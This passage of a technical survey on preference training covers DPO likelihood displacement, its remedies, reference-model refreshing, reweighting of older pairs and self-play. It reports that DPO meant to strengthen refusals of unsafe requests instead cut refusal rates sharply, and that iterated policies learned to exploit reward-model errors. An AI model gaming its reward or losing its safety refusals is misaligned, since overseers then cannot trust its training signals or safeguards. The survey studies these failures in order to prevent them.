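*Unintentional Unalignment* by Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), the founding study of displacement, separates benign displacement, in which the probability moves to equally good responses, from catastrophic displacement, in which it moves to much worse ones. The researchers first trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and each response was a single token. The table gives the probability of the chosen token at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

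| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Start | Lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" after a space, variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

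When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the chosen answer, which is harmless. But when they had similar meanings, some of it moved to an answer with the opposite meaning.

These results come from the way the model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and takes its inner product with a separate vector for each token. The token vectors behave like the independent logits above, but all the tokens share the hidden embedding. Training moves this embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Much of what the vectors for "No" and "Never" have in common cancels in the subtraction, so the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no. Any token whose vector points that way gains probability.

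For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all token positions in the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2.$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. The formula resembles the condition $a \cdot b > \|a\|^2$, with embeddings in place of gradients, and computing it takes only one run of the model over the data. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of CHES. In every model, training on higher-scoring sets caused larger falls, while training on the lowest-scoring sets raised the likelihood of the chosen responses. Edit distance did not predict the falls. CHES tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, so removing pairs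 with high raw scores would favour pairs in which the longer response was chosen. The researchers therefore correct for length when filtering.

In their main experiment, they tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. They always preferred a refusal to a response that complied, and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

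Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES turned the drop in refusals into a rise, and so did adding a term to the loss that rewards the chosen response's likelihood. Filtering raised refusals more. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs that showed the model the difference it was supposed to learn. But it discarded most of the data, and keeping much more than 15% of the pairs brought the problem back.

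Displacement is unusually dangerous in the refusal task because the alternative to a refusal is often the behaviour that training is meant to prevent. DPO usually improves models at general instruction following, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

When a chosen response's probability starts to fall, it may keep falling. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, or passes through the data. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. Their regularisation was weak ($\beta = 0.01$), so a stronger setting might give a lower figure. Still, if many probabilities fall in the first epoch, a second epoch on the same pairs is unlikely to reverse this.

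### Self-generated pairs

Self-generated responses are usually probable under the policy and similar to each other, as Shen and colleagues found for Mistral. These two properties have opposite effects on displacement.

The high probability of the rejected response helps keep other responses from losing probability. Once the two responses diverge, the model predicts each rejected token in a context that the chosen response does not share, so the denominators no longer cancel. Suppose the policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rejected response continues with C. A large step against C changes the three logits by 0.90, 0.09 and −0.99. A rises to 0.96, and B falls to 0.04 even though it was not the rejected token. If the rejected response continues with A instead, a step of the same size lowers A to 0.88 and raises B to 0.11. Pushing down an improbable token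 therefore concentrates probability on the most probable one, which researchers call the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason why on-policy DPO often works better. It also reduces the effect in off-policy training by making the rejected responses more probable before DPO begins.

On-policy pairs tend to train better models. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own pairs. With pairs written by another model, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero or negative. But these results are benchmark scores, which can rise while the chosen responses lose probability.

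Displacement is more likely when the two responses are similar. The refusal experiment shows that on-policy sampling does not prevent harm, since both of its models trained entirely on their own responses. A well-aligned policy may be at particular risk, because it often produces two acceptable answers that differ only in style. Two studies report similar effects in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several fresh samples for each prompt. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the likelihood of correct responses often rose very little or fell. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that this likelihood dropped sharply after about 120 steps in models that use search tools, and that training then broke down. The second study attributes this to improbable incorrect responses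 whose embeddings are similar to those of correct ones.

Any protection from on-policy sampling also weakens during a round. The rejected responses are probable when the policy generates them, but training makes them less so, and by a second epoch they may be as improbable as text from another model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that training suppresses a response especially severely when it is already improbable. Fresh samples restore the high probability, but they don't make the two responses in a pair less similar. Developers can reduce the risk from similarity by dropping pairs that differ only trivially.

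However, some decline on self-generated pairs is unavoidable. If both responses are independent, unmodified samples from the reference model, their log-ratios over many new pairs average $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. If the chosen responses average 1, the rejected ones must average −1 or lower. A policy that has learned to write better answers than both of its old ones will also assign both a lower probability. The KL limit doesn't apply to external pairs, to pairs selected as the best and worst of N, or to the training pairs themselves, which the policy can memorise.

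### Remedies

The most direct remedy adds a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 200-token response, the extra term initially pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's. But this weight stays constant while DPO's shrinks, and the two are equal when the label likelihood reaches 0.95.

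In each round, Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to every problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pang and colleagues paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and added a human-written solution to the correct set. The table shows accuracy on the test problems after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% |
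| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

The likelihood of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose when the likelihood term was added. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions also made the rejected ones more likely, which may explain why it did worse than DPO with the likelihood term. Fine-tuning first and then running plain DPO reached only 60.3%, so the likelihood term has to be applied during preference training. Three further rounds raised accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, less than the 78.0% from a second round. This is strong evidence for the likelihood term in mathematics, where the chosen solution is usually worth imitating. It is less clear that a policy should imitate the better of two mediocre answers to an open-ended question.

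*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the push against the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. The chosen response's likelihood then falls only if $f\,(a \cdot b)$ exceeds $\|a\|^2$. In the refusal example, $f$ would have to be below one sixth to prevent a fall. Yang and colleagues prove that the chosen log-probability after a DPO-Shift step differs from that after an ordinary DPO step by an amount proportional to $1-f$ and to a weighted average of $a \cdot b$. Because $a \cdot b$ was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs under Llama 3 8B, the chosen responses usually benefit. The drawback is a smaller gap between the two responses.

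On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model scores out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.44 with $f = 0.95$. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed value beat DPO, but raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 improved the score from 6.88 to 7.04. These differences are small and irregular, so it is hard to say whether the method improves answers. The effect on likelihood is much clearer, with a perplexity on held-out chosen responses of 4.5 for $f = 0.95$ and 19.0 for DPO. Setting $f$ to 1.05 made the model produce unreadable text.

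*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) drops the reference model and combines three terms: the first rewards the likelihood of the chosen response, the second penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response, and the third widens the gap between the two responses only until it reaches a set margin. At the paper's settings, a rejected token with a probability of 1% incurs about 150 times the penalty of one at 50%. The second term addresses squeezing, which a likelihood term on the chosen response does not address.

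SLIME scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench for all three models tested, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters. On Gemma3-4B, for example, it scored 6.15 against DPO's 5.15. On Arena-Hard, DPO was ahead for Llama3.2-3B (11.1 against 9.7), and SLIME's leads on the other two models were small. Removing the chosen-response term lowered Gemma3-4B's MT-Bench score to 5.21, while removing the rejected-response term lowered it to 5.74, so most of the benefit seems to come from the chosen-response term, an idea Pang and colleagues also used. SLIME has seven hyperparameters, which makes it harder to tune than DPO.

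SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, changes the measure of distance from the reference model. They show that the DPO loss also fits a version of the problem that penalises distance only on responses in the dataset. Under mild conditions, the solution to that version gives each of those responses at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. Their distance measure removes this incentive by replacing each log-ratio $h$ in the loss with $h e^{-h}$, which is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $e^{-h}$. If a response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ becomes ten times as large. The table gives win rates against the starting model on the summarisation task, as judged by GPT-4.

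| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

The likelihoods of chosen responses still fell under SquaredPO, but less, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first epoch kept falling throughout. SquaredPO clearly prevented the damage from long training, but it hardly improved on the starting model. Much of its stability may come from stronger regularisation. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.01, if the chosen log-ratio is 0 and the rejected one is −4, the label likelihood is 0.51 under DPO but 0.90 under SquaredPO. SquaredPO therefore fits a pair after much smaller changes in likelihood than DPO needs. A comparison with DPO at a larger $\beta$ would show how much the new distance measure contributes.

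Another option is to use similar pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) does with difficult pairs. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, this method did better than adding a likelihood term to DPO.

Small studies can easily overstate the benefits of a new loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and none beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple tests. The best variant, ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, scored 4.1 points higher than plain DPO. With five runs per variant and a strict correction, the study could have missed a real gain of that size. A likelihood term is a sensible first remedy for harmful displacement because it is simple and has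 the strongest ablation evidence. If many pairs are nearly identical, filtering those pairs out may help more.

### What to log

Training software often reports $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the "reward" of each response. Developers need separate curves for the chosen and rejected responses, since the loss, the gap and the preference accuracy can all look healthy during displacement. The main patterns are:

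| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The intended result |
| Rises | Rises less | Both are becoming more likely, which is a problem if the rejected response is harmful |
| Falls | Falls further | Displacement, which may be benign or harmful |
| Stays flat | Falls very far | The chosen response is stable, but squeezing is possible |

The last pattern appears in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), where the loss includes a likelihood term. The chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while the rejected reward fell to −14.2. At that point the label likelihood is above 0.999999, so lowering the rejected response's likelihood further has almost no benefit.

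It helps to track both likelihoods throughout training, because their final values don't show how they changed along the way. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the chosen reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined steadily while the rejected reward also fell. Plotting the same curves for held-out pairs shows whether a rise in the likelihood of chosen responses is more than memorisation. It also helps to record the share of chosen responses with negative log-ratios, because an average can hide many falls behind a few large gains. After the reference model is refreshed, all log-ratios restart at zero, so the raw log-probabilities are needed to see a decline that continues across rounds.

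Per-token values help interpret a fall in likelihood. A log-ratio of −5 spread evenly over 400 tokens lowers each token's probability by about 1%, which probably means little. If the whole fall comes from the first word of a refusal, and that word started with a probability of 0.95, its probability drops to 0.006 and the model will almost never begin a refusal that way.

Even a per-token log covers only the two responses in the pair. To find out which other responses gained probability, the developer has to sample new responses at each checkpoint, run the judge on them, and separately count any behaviour that must not change, such as refusing dangerous requests. If the chosen log-ratio falls while the new samples improve, the displacement is probably harmless. If refusals or correct answers become rarer, the developer should stop the run and inspect the pairs whose two responses are most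 similar.

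## Setting up the next round

After a round, the developer has a newly trained policy, the reference model for that round and a set of used pairs. Before sampling again, the developer has to choose which weights to train from, which model to use as the reference, how many new pairs to collect, and whether to keep training on the old ones.

### Starting weights

Most iterative DPO recipes start each round from the latest policy. The main alternative is to restart each round from the supervised fine-tuned model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the two, along with a compromise that averages the last policy's parameters with those it started from. They ran four rounds of RLHF with PPO on a 410-million-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers, and in each round they trained a much smaller reward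 model on its labels.

Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round learned to exploit errors in the small reward model and did not recover. Their average scores from the large reward model were no higher than zero in the last two rounds. The averaged starting point gave steady improvement but couldn't fix the worst runs. This was a harsh test, since the penalty for moving away from the reference model was very weak and some policies ended up more than 200 nats from it.

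The result doesn't carry over directly to DPO. In RLHF, the reward model retains what it learned from earlier labels, so restarting the policy loses little. DPO has no separate reward model, so restarting from the original weights and training only on the newest pairs loses much of what the earlier rounds achieved. Those pairs are also off-policy for the restarted model. Restarting can keep unwanted traits from building up over the rounds, but with DPO it makes most sense when the older pairs stay in the training set.

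### Refreshing the reference model

An exact round of DPO multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the developer refreshes the reference after every round, these factors accumulate. With $r_t$ for the reward in round $t$, the policy after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\Big).$$

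If the rewards are the same in every round, their sum is $Tr$, and the final policy is the one a single round would reach with regularisation strength $\beta/T$. With a fixed reference, the policy depends only on the last round's rewards, so repeating a round that is solved exactly, with the same rewards, changes nothing.

Suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. One round multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Two refreshed rounds multiply them by about 55, and three by about 400. If the two responses start out equally likely, the better one has 88% of their combined probability after one round and 99.8% after three.

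The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it overrates the longer of two responses by 0.05, the odds shift towards that response by a factor of 1.6 after one round and 4.5 after three. Random errors that differ between rounds partly cancel, but a constant bias accumulates with each refresh.

Refreshing the reference model each round also loosens IPO's limit on the gap. When the same response always wins, each round adds another $1/(2\beta)$ to the gap. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, the preferred response's probability is 0.62 after one round and 0.82 after three.

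On this account, refreshing has no advantage over starting with a smaller $\beta$ if training reaches the optimum. Real training stops short of it, so the two differ. DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its log-ratios widens. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 20, the weight has fallen to 0.012. A refresh restores it to 0.05, whereas cutting $\beta$ to a third would leave it at 0.011.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, therefore refresh the reference during a single training run, which they call Trust-Region DPO. The hard version copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. The soft version mixes their parameters at every step:

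$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version that mixes the parameters only at set intervals. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that once the likelihoods of both responses begin to fall, the loss flattens and makes the fall hard to reverse, and that a refresh helps by restoring its curvature. A toy experiment supports this.

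The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. A base model was trained on UltraFeedback pairs, and the instruction-tuned model was trained on pairs of its own responses.

| Loss and pairs | Fixed reference | Soft refresh | Hard refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO, UltraFeedback | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
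| DPO, self-generated | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| IPO, self-generated | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |

These are large gains, especially on external pairs, although the fixed-reference scores come from an earlier paper whose set-up the researchers copied. On Arena-Hard, the hard refresh made no difference to DPO with self-generated pairs. Results for Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation were less consistent. The soft version beat plain DPO on both tasks at 2.8 billion parameters but did worse on both at 6.9 billion.

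Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied $\beta$. At large KL divergences from the original model, GPT-4 graded policies trained with a refreshed reference higher than fixed-reference policies at the same divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ did not reproduce the benefit of refreshing. This is decent evidence that the $\beta/T$ rule describes the policy training is heading toward better than it describes the policy a short run reaches.

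The scores in the table come from a surprisingly aggressive soft setting, with $\alpha = 0.8$ at every step. The reference then trails the policy by a fraction of a step, so every label likelihood stays near one half and all pairs get almost equal weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate when all pairs have equal weight, so this setting may be risky in long runs.

Keeping the original reference can also fail. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics with online DPO. When they didn't refresh the reference, the model's answers became so short that its reward on held-out problems dropped. But Dong and colleagues kept one reference for all three of their rounds and got good results.

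### Merging past policies

A refresh makes the latest policy the anchor for the next round, including whatever it learned from wrong labels. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, instead build the reference from a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

The method freezes the policies and learns only the weights $\alpha_t$, so that the merged model favours the chosen responses in labelled pairs. An entropy term stops one policy from taking all the weight.

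They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, using a reward model as the judge and randomly flipping a share of the labels. The table shows win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano.

| Labels flipped | Refresh, round 1 | Refresh, round 2 | Refresh, round 3 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
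| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With a moderate share of wrong labels, ordinary refreshing peaks in the second round and then declines, while merging keeps improving. Neither method can help when 50% of the labels are flipped, because the labels then contain no information, and at 70% most of them are wrong. With 10% flipped, a plain average of the policies reached 63.7%, so learning the weights accounts for roughly half of the gain.

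Part of the benefit may come from only partly refreshing the reference. Averaging parameters roughly averages log-probabilities when the changes are small. If that holds here, merging all policies with equal weights, including the starting model, would multiply the odds in the earlier example by about 39 in three rounds, compared with 7.4 for a fixed reference and 400 for full refreshes. Fu and Xue report no multi-round run with a fixed reference, so it's unclear whether merging works better than not refreshing.

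### Pairs per round

Pairs become stale during a round, which favours smaller rounds. Shen and colleagues tested this by varying the number of pairs per round while keeping the total constant. Training in many small rounds was more stable and reached higher scores than training in a few large ones. Below a certain size, the gain was marginal and switching between sampling and training became inconvenient, so they chose 20,000 pairs per round. But they also updated the reference after every round, so more rounds meant weaker regularisation, by the $\beta/T$ rule. Their comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fresher samples.

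Lanchantin and colleagues tried much smaller rounds on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, varying how many training updates they ran before sending the new weights to the sampling software. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after training on mathematics, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o, after training on chat prompts.

| Updates between new samples | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
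|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| No new samples | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| 5 | Not tested | 58.5% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Fresh samples made a big difference, especially for chat, but drawing them every ten updates instead of after each one made little difference. In the chat experiment, 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts, so ten updates used only about 300, whereas Dong and colleagues used 20,000 per round. A somewhat longer interval also saves time, because responses to all of its prompts can be generated in parallel. Some of these runs refreshed the reference along with the sampler, so the cause of the gains is uncertain here too.

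Returns from additional rounds usually diminish quickly. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds and updated the reward model in each. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 62.7%, then 64.0%, then 65.8%. Wolf and colleagues also saw most of their gains level off after three rounds. In another experiment, Tu, Lin and colleagues ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 problems and an answer checker as the judge. The model averaged 48.2% on five harder benchmarks. Three comparable models, two trained with reinforcement learning and one with iterative DPO, scored between 47.0% and 48.8%, while the six-round run needed only one 80-gigabyte GPU. The method depends heavily on the starting model, and a single round barely helped Llama 3.1 8B.

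Developers of recent models don't always organise preference training as a series of similar rounds. The Apertus 1.5 models went through only the one or two distinct stages described earlier. Lanchantin and colleagues note that GRPO, which samples continuously, has become widely used for training models to reason. In their tests, GRPO scored 58.1% on MATH-500 and 59.1% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as DPO with frequent new samples. Choosing between separate rounds and continuous training therefore now largely means deciding how often to update the sampler.

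### Growing length and the AIPO loss

Shen and colleagues first ran a single round to find out which part of the data mattered most. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, they replaced GPT-4's labels with those of PairRM, a small ranking model, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate barely changed (20.8% against 20.4%). Switching to self-generated responses brought the larger gain described earlier, to 23.7%, and having the model write the prompts as well raised the win rate to 26.0%. In a separate comparison, PairRM was also a better judge than the model itself (23.9% against 21.0%).

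Further rounds raised the scores but made the answers much longer, to the point where length limited further improvement. To counter this, Shen and colleagues developed a modified loss, AIPO. Let $s_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}]\big) - \lambda\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

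With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ at zero, this is DPO. A positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to pairs in which the reference model already preferred the chosen response, and less to pairs in which it preferred the rejected one. The rationale is that judges often mislabel pairs of near-identical responses, so a label that matches the reference model's preference is more trustworthy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, an $s_{\text{ref}}$ of 40 raises a pair's initial weight by a tenth, and −40 lowers it by a tenth. The effect is negligible at 2.6, the average that Shen and colleagues measured for self-generated pairs, so the term matters mainly for pairs with $s_{\text{ref}}$ unusually far from zero.

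It also acts as a mild length penalty, because $s_{\text{ref}}$ tends to be lower when the chosen response is the longer one (correlation −0.47). In multi-round tests, the $\alpha$ term alone gave competitive scores with shorter answers, though the likelihoods of both responses fell. Adding the likelihood term slowed this fall and improved scores at a given length. The likelihood term did little for plain DPO, and Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from it in mathematics, where the likelihoods of chosen responses hardly fell even without it.

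The benchmark results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 3 8B trained with AIPO scored 46.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.8% for the self-play method SPPO, and its answers were slightly shorter. For Mistral-7B, AIPO led SPPO by only 1.1 points, and its answers were 12% longer. Mistral Large trained with AIPO scored 81.6% on Arena-Hard, just ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers chose the best round by its score on the same benchmark.

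### Reusing older pairs

Old pairs can be reused without new labeling. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training the reward model on all the labels so far clearly beat using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. A DPO policy, however, mainly needs correction on responses that it still produces.

Refreshing the reference also restores the full weight of old pairs that the policy has already fitted, so training pushes the two responses in each pair apart again. This may explain why more DPO on the original pairs with a refreshed reference did so much damage to Zephyr-7B in the DICE experiments, although it helped Llama 3 8B.

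Likelihoods offer a way to correct for the age of a pair. The standard tool is importance sampling, which Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, state as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[f(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

An average over samples from $p$ thus equals a weighted average over samples from $q$. For two responses drawn independently from an older policy, the exact weight is

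$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the developer saved the old log-probabilities, this takes one scoring run per response. Pairs made of the best and worst samples need a further correction, because the probability of drawing such a pair also depends on how the other samples rank.

In practice, the weights vary far too much when responses are long. Suppose the two policies differ by about 0.1 in the log-probability of each token, independently and in either direction. For two 50-token responses, the log of the weight then has a variance of 1, and the weighted pairs are worth about 37% as many unweighted ones. For two 400-token responses, the variance is 8 and the share falls to 0.03%, so a handful of pairs out of 10,000 would determine almost the whole update. Truncating extreme weights reduces their variance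 but introduces some bias. Liu and colleagues truncate weights in TIS-DPO, although their weights estimate how much each token contributes to the reward, not a pair's age.

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, use a tamer weight in Weighted Preference Optimization. They multiply the DPO loss of each pair by $w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$, where

$$w(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\right)$$

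is the geometric mean of the token probabilities under the current policy. The gradient treats the weight as a constant. At the average per-token log-probabilities that Shen and colleagues measured, a self-generated pair would get a weight of 0.58 and an external pair 0.05. Without length normalisation, the two weights would differ by a factor of about $10^{262}$.

This simple weight is lower for prompts on which the policy spreads its probability over many tokens, even when the policy generated both responses. The default version of WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position, which is $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$ over the vocabulary. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 0.82, so the likely token counts as 1.10 and the unlikely one as 0.12. If both have a probability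 of 0.5, each counts as 1.

On UltraFeedback pairs, WPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate over DPO from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral-7B model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over five runs. Without the division, the Mistral model reached only 22.0%. The weights also improved IPO, from 25.0% to 29.4%. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, but weighting by the chosen response alone was often worse than DPO. This fits the evidence on squeezing, since pushing down an already improbable response does the most harm.

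WPO is only a heuristic as a correction for old data, though. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the exact weight needs the old policy's probability in the denominator. WPO leaves it out, which is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to produce every response. For pairs from earlier rounds, sampling has already favoured probable responses, and WPO favours them again. Normalising the exact ratio by length isn't a good alternative, because differences as small as those above would make nearly every weight close to 1.

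WPO also doesn't replace regularisation. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model to prefer human recordings to its own output. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model's word error rate rose from 3.9% to 4.6% with DPO and 4.8% with WPO. At $\beta = 0.01$, it rose to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO. The original WPO experiments used 0.01 without this problem, so a value that works for text may be far too low in other domains.

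A 2026 proposal weights data by how much they still have to teach. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, train a small language model on the previous round's data and use it to score new samples. If $\ell(x)$ is the negative log-probability per token of a sample and $\bar\ell_{t-1}$ is the previous round's average, the weight is

$$\max\big(\ell(x) - \bar\ell_{t-1},\, 0\big).$$

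If the average is 1.2, a sample at 1.5 gets a weight of 0.3 and one at 1.1 gets a weight of zero. In one 15-round run with unweighted data, the average gain per round reached zero in round 3 and accuracy peaked in round 4. The measure may therefore also help developers decide when to stop.

Wang and colleagues apply these weights to questions and answers in GRPO, and using them for DPO pairs would be new. It would also conflict with WPO, which favours text that is probable under the current policy, whereas this method favours text that is hard to predict from the previous round. Both favour a response only if the policy has recently begun to produce it. Novelty alone is a poor guide because gibberish is also hard to predict, and the method still relies on the judge to detect it.

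## Self-play training when preferences do not fit a single score

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO requires the log-odds around any such cycle to sum to zero. Here they sum to $3\log 4 \approx 4.16$, so no set of scores can reproduce the judge's preferences. The best-fitting scores depend on how often the policy produces each response. If all three comparisons are equally common, every response gets the same score, and the fitted model predicts a 50% preference in each comparison. If the policy rarely produces C, most comparisons are between A and B, so A gets the highest score. Once training has made A dominant, most comparisons involve A, and C gets the highest score because it usually beats A.

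People with different tastes can produce such a circle even if each person is consistent. If a third of them rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each preference in the circle has a probability of 2/3. Consistent people can't produce a stronger circle, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. A circle in which each preference has a probability of 0.8 therefore requires an inconsistent judge. Pairwise models such as PairRM can be inconsistent because they process both responses together, without scoring each one separately.

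### A game between two policies

Policies can be compared without scores by how often one's responses beat the other's. The win rate of a response $y$ against a policy $\pi$, written $P(y \succ \pi)$, is the probability that $y$ beats a response sampled from $\pi$. In the game, each of two players chooses a policy to maximise its win rate against the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching. This game is symmetric, so both players can use the same equilibrium policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

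If a policy gives A, B and C probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the win rates against it are

$$A: 0.5 + 0.3(b-c), \qquad B: 0.5 + 0.3(c-a), \qquad C: 0.5 + 0.3(a-b).$$

At equilibrium none of these win rates can exceed one half, so $b \le c \le a \le b$, and all three probabilities must be one third. A policy that always answers A loses to C 80% of the time. Researchers measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap. Here, that is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. For the policy that always answers A, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

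When preferences fit a single score, the equilibrium is to give the highest-scoring response every time. The game therefore leads to a different policy only when no response beats all the others.

### SPIN: the model against human answers

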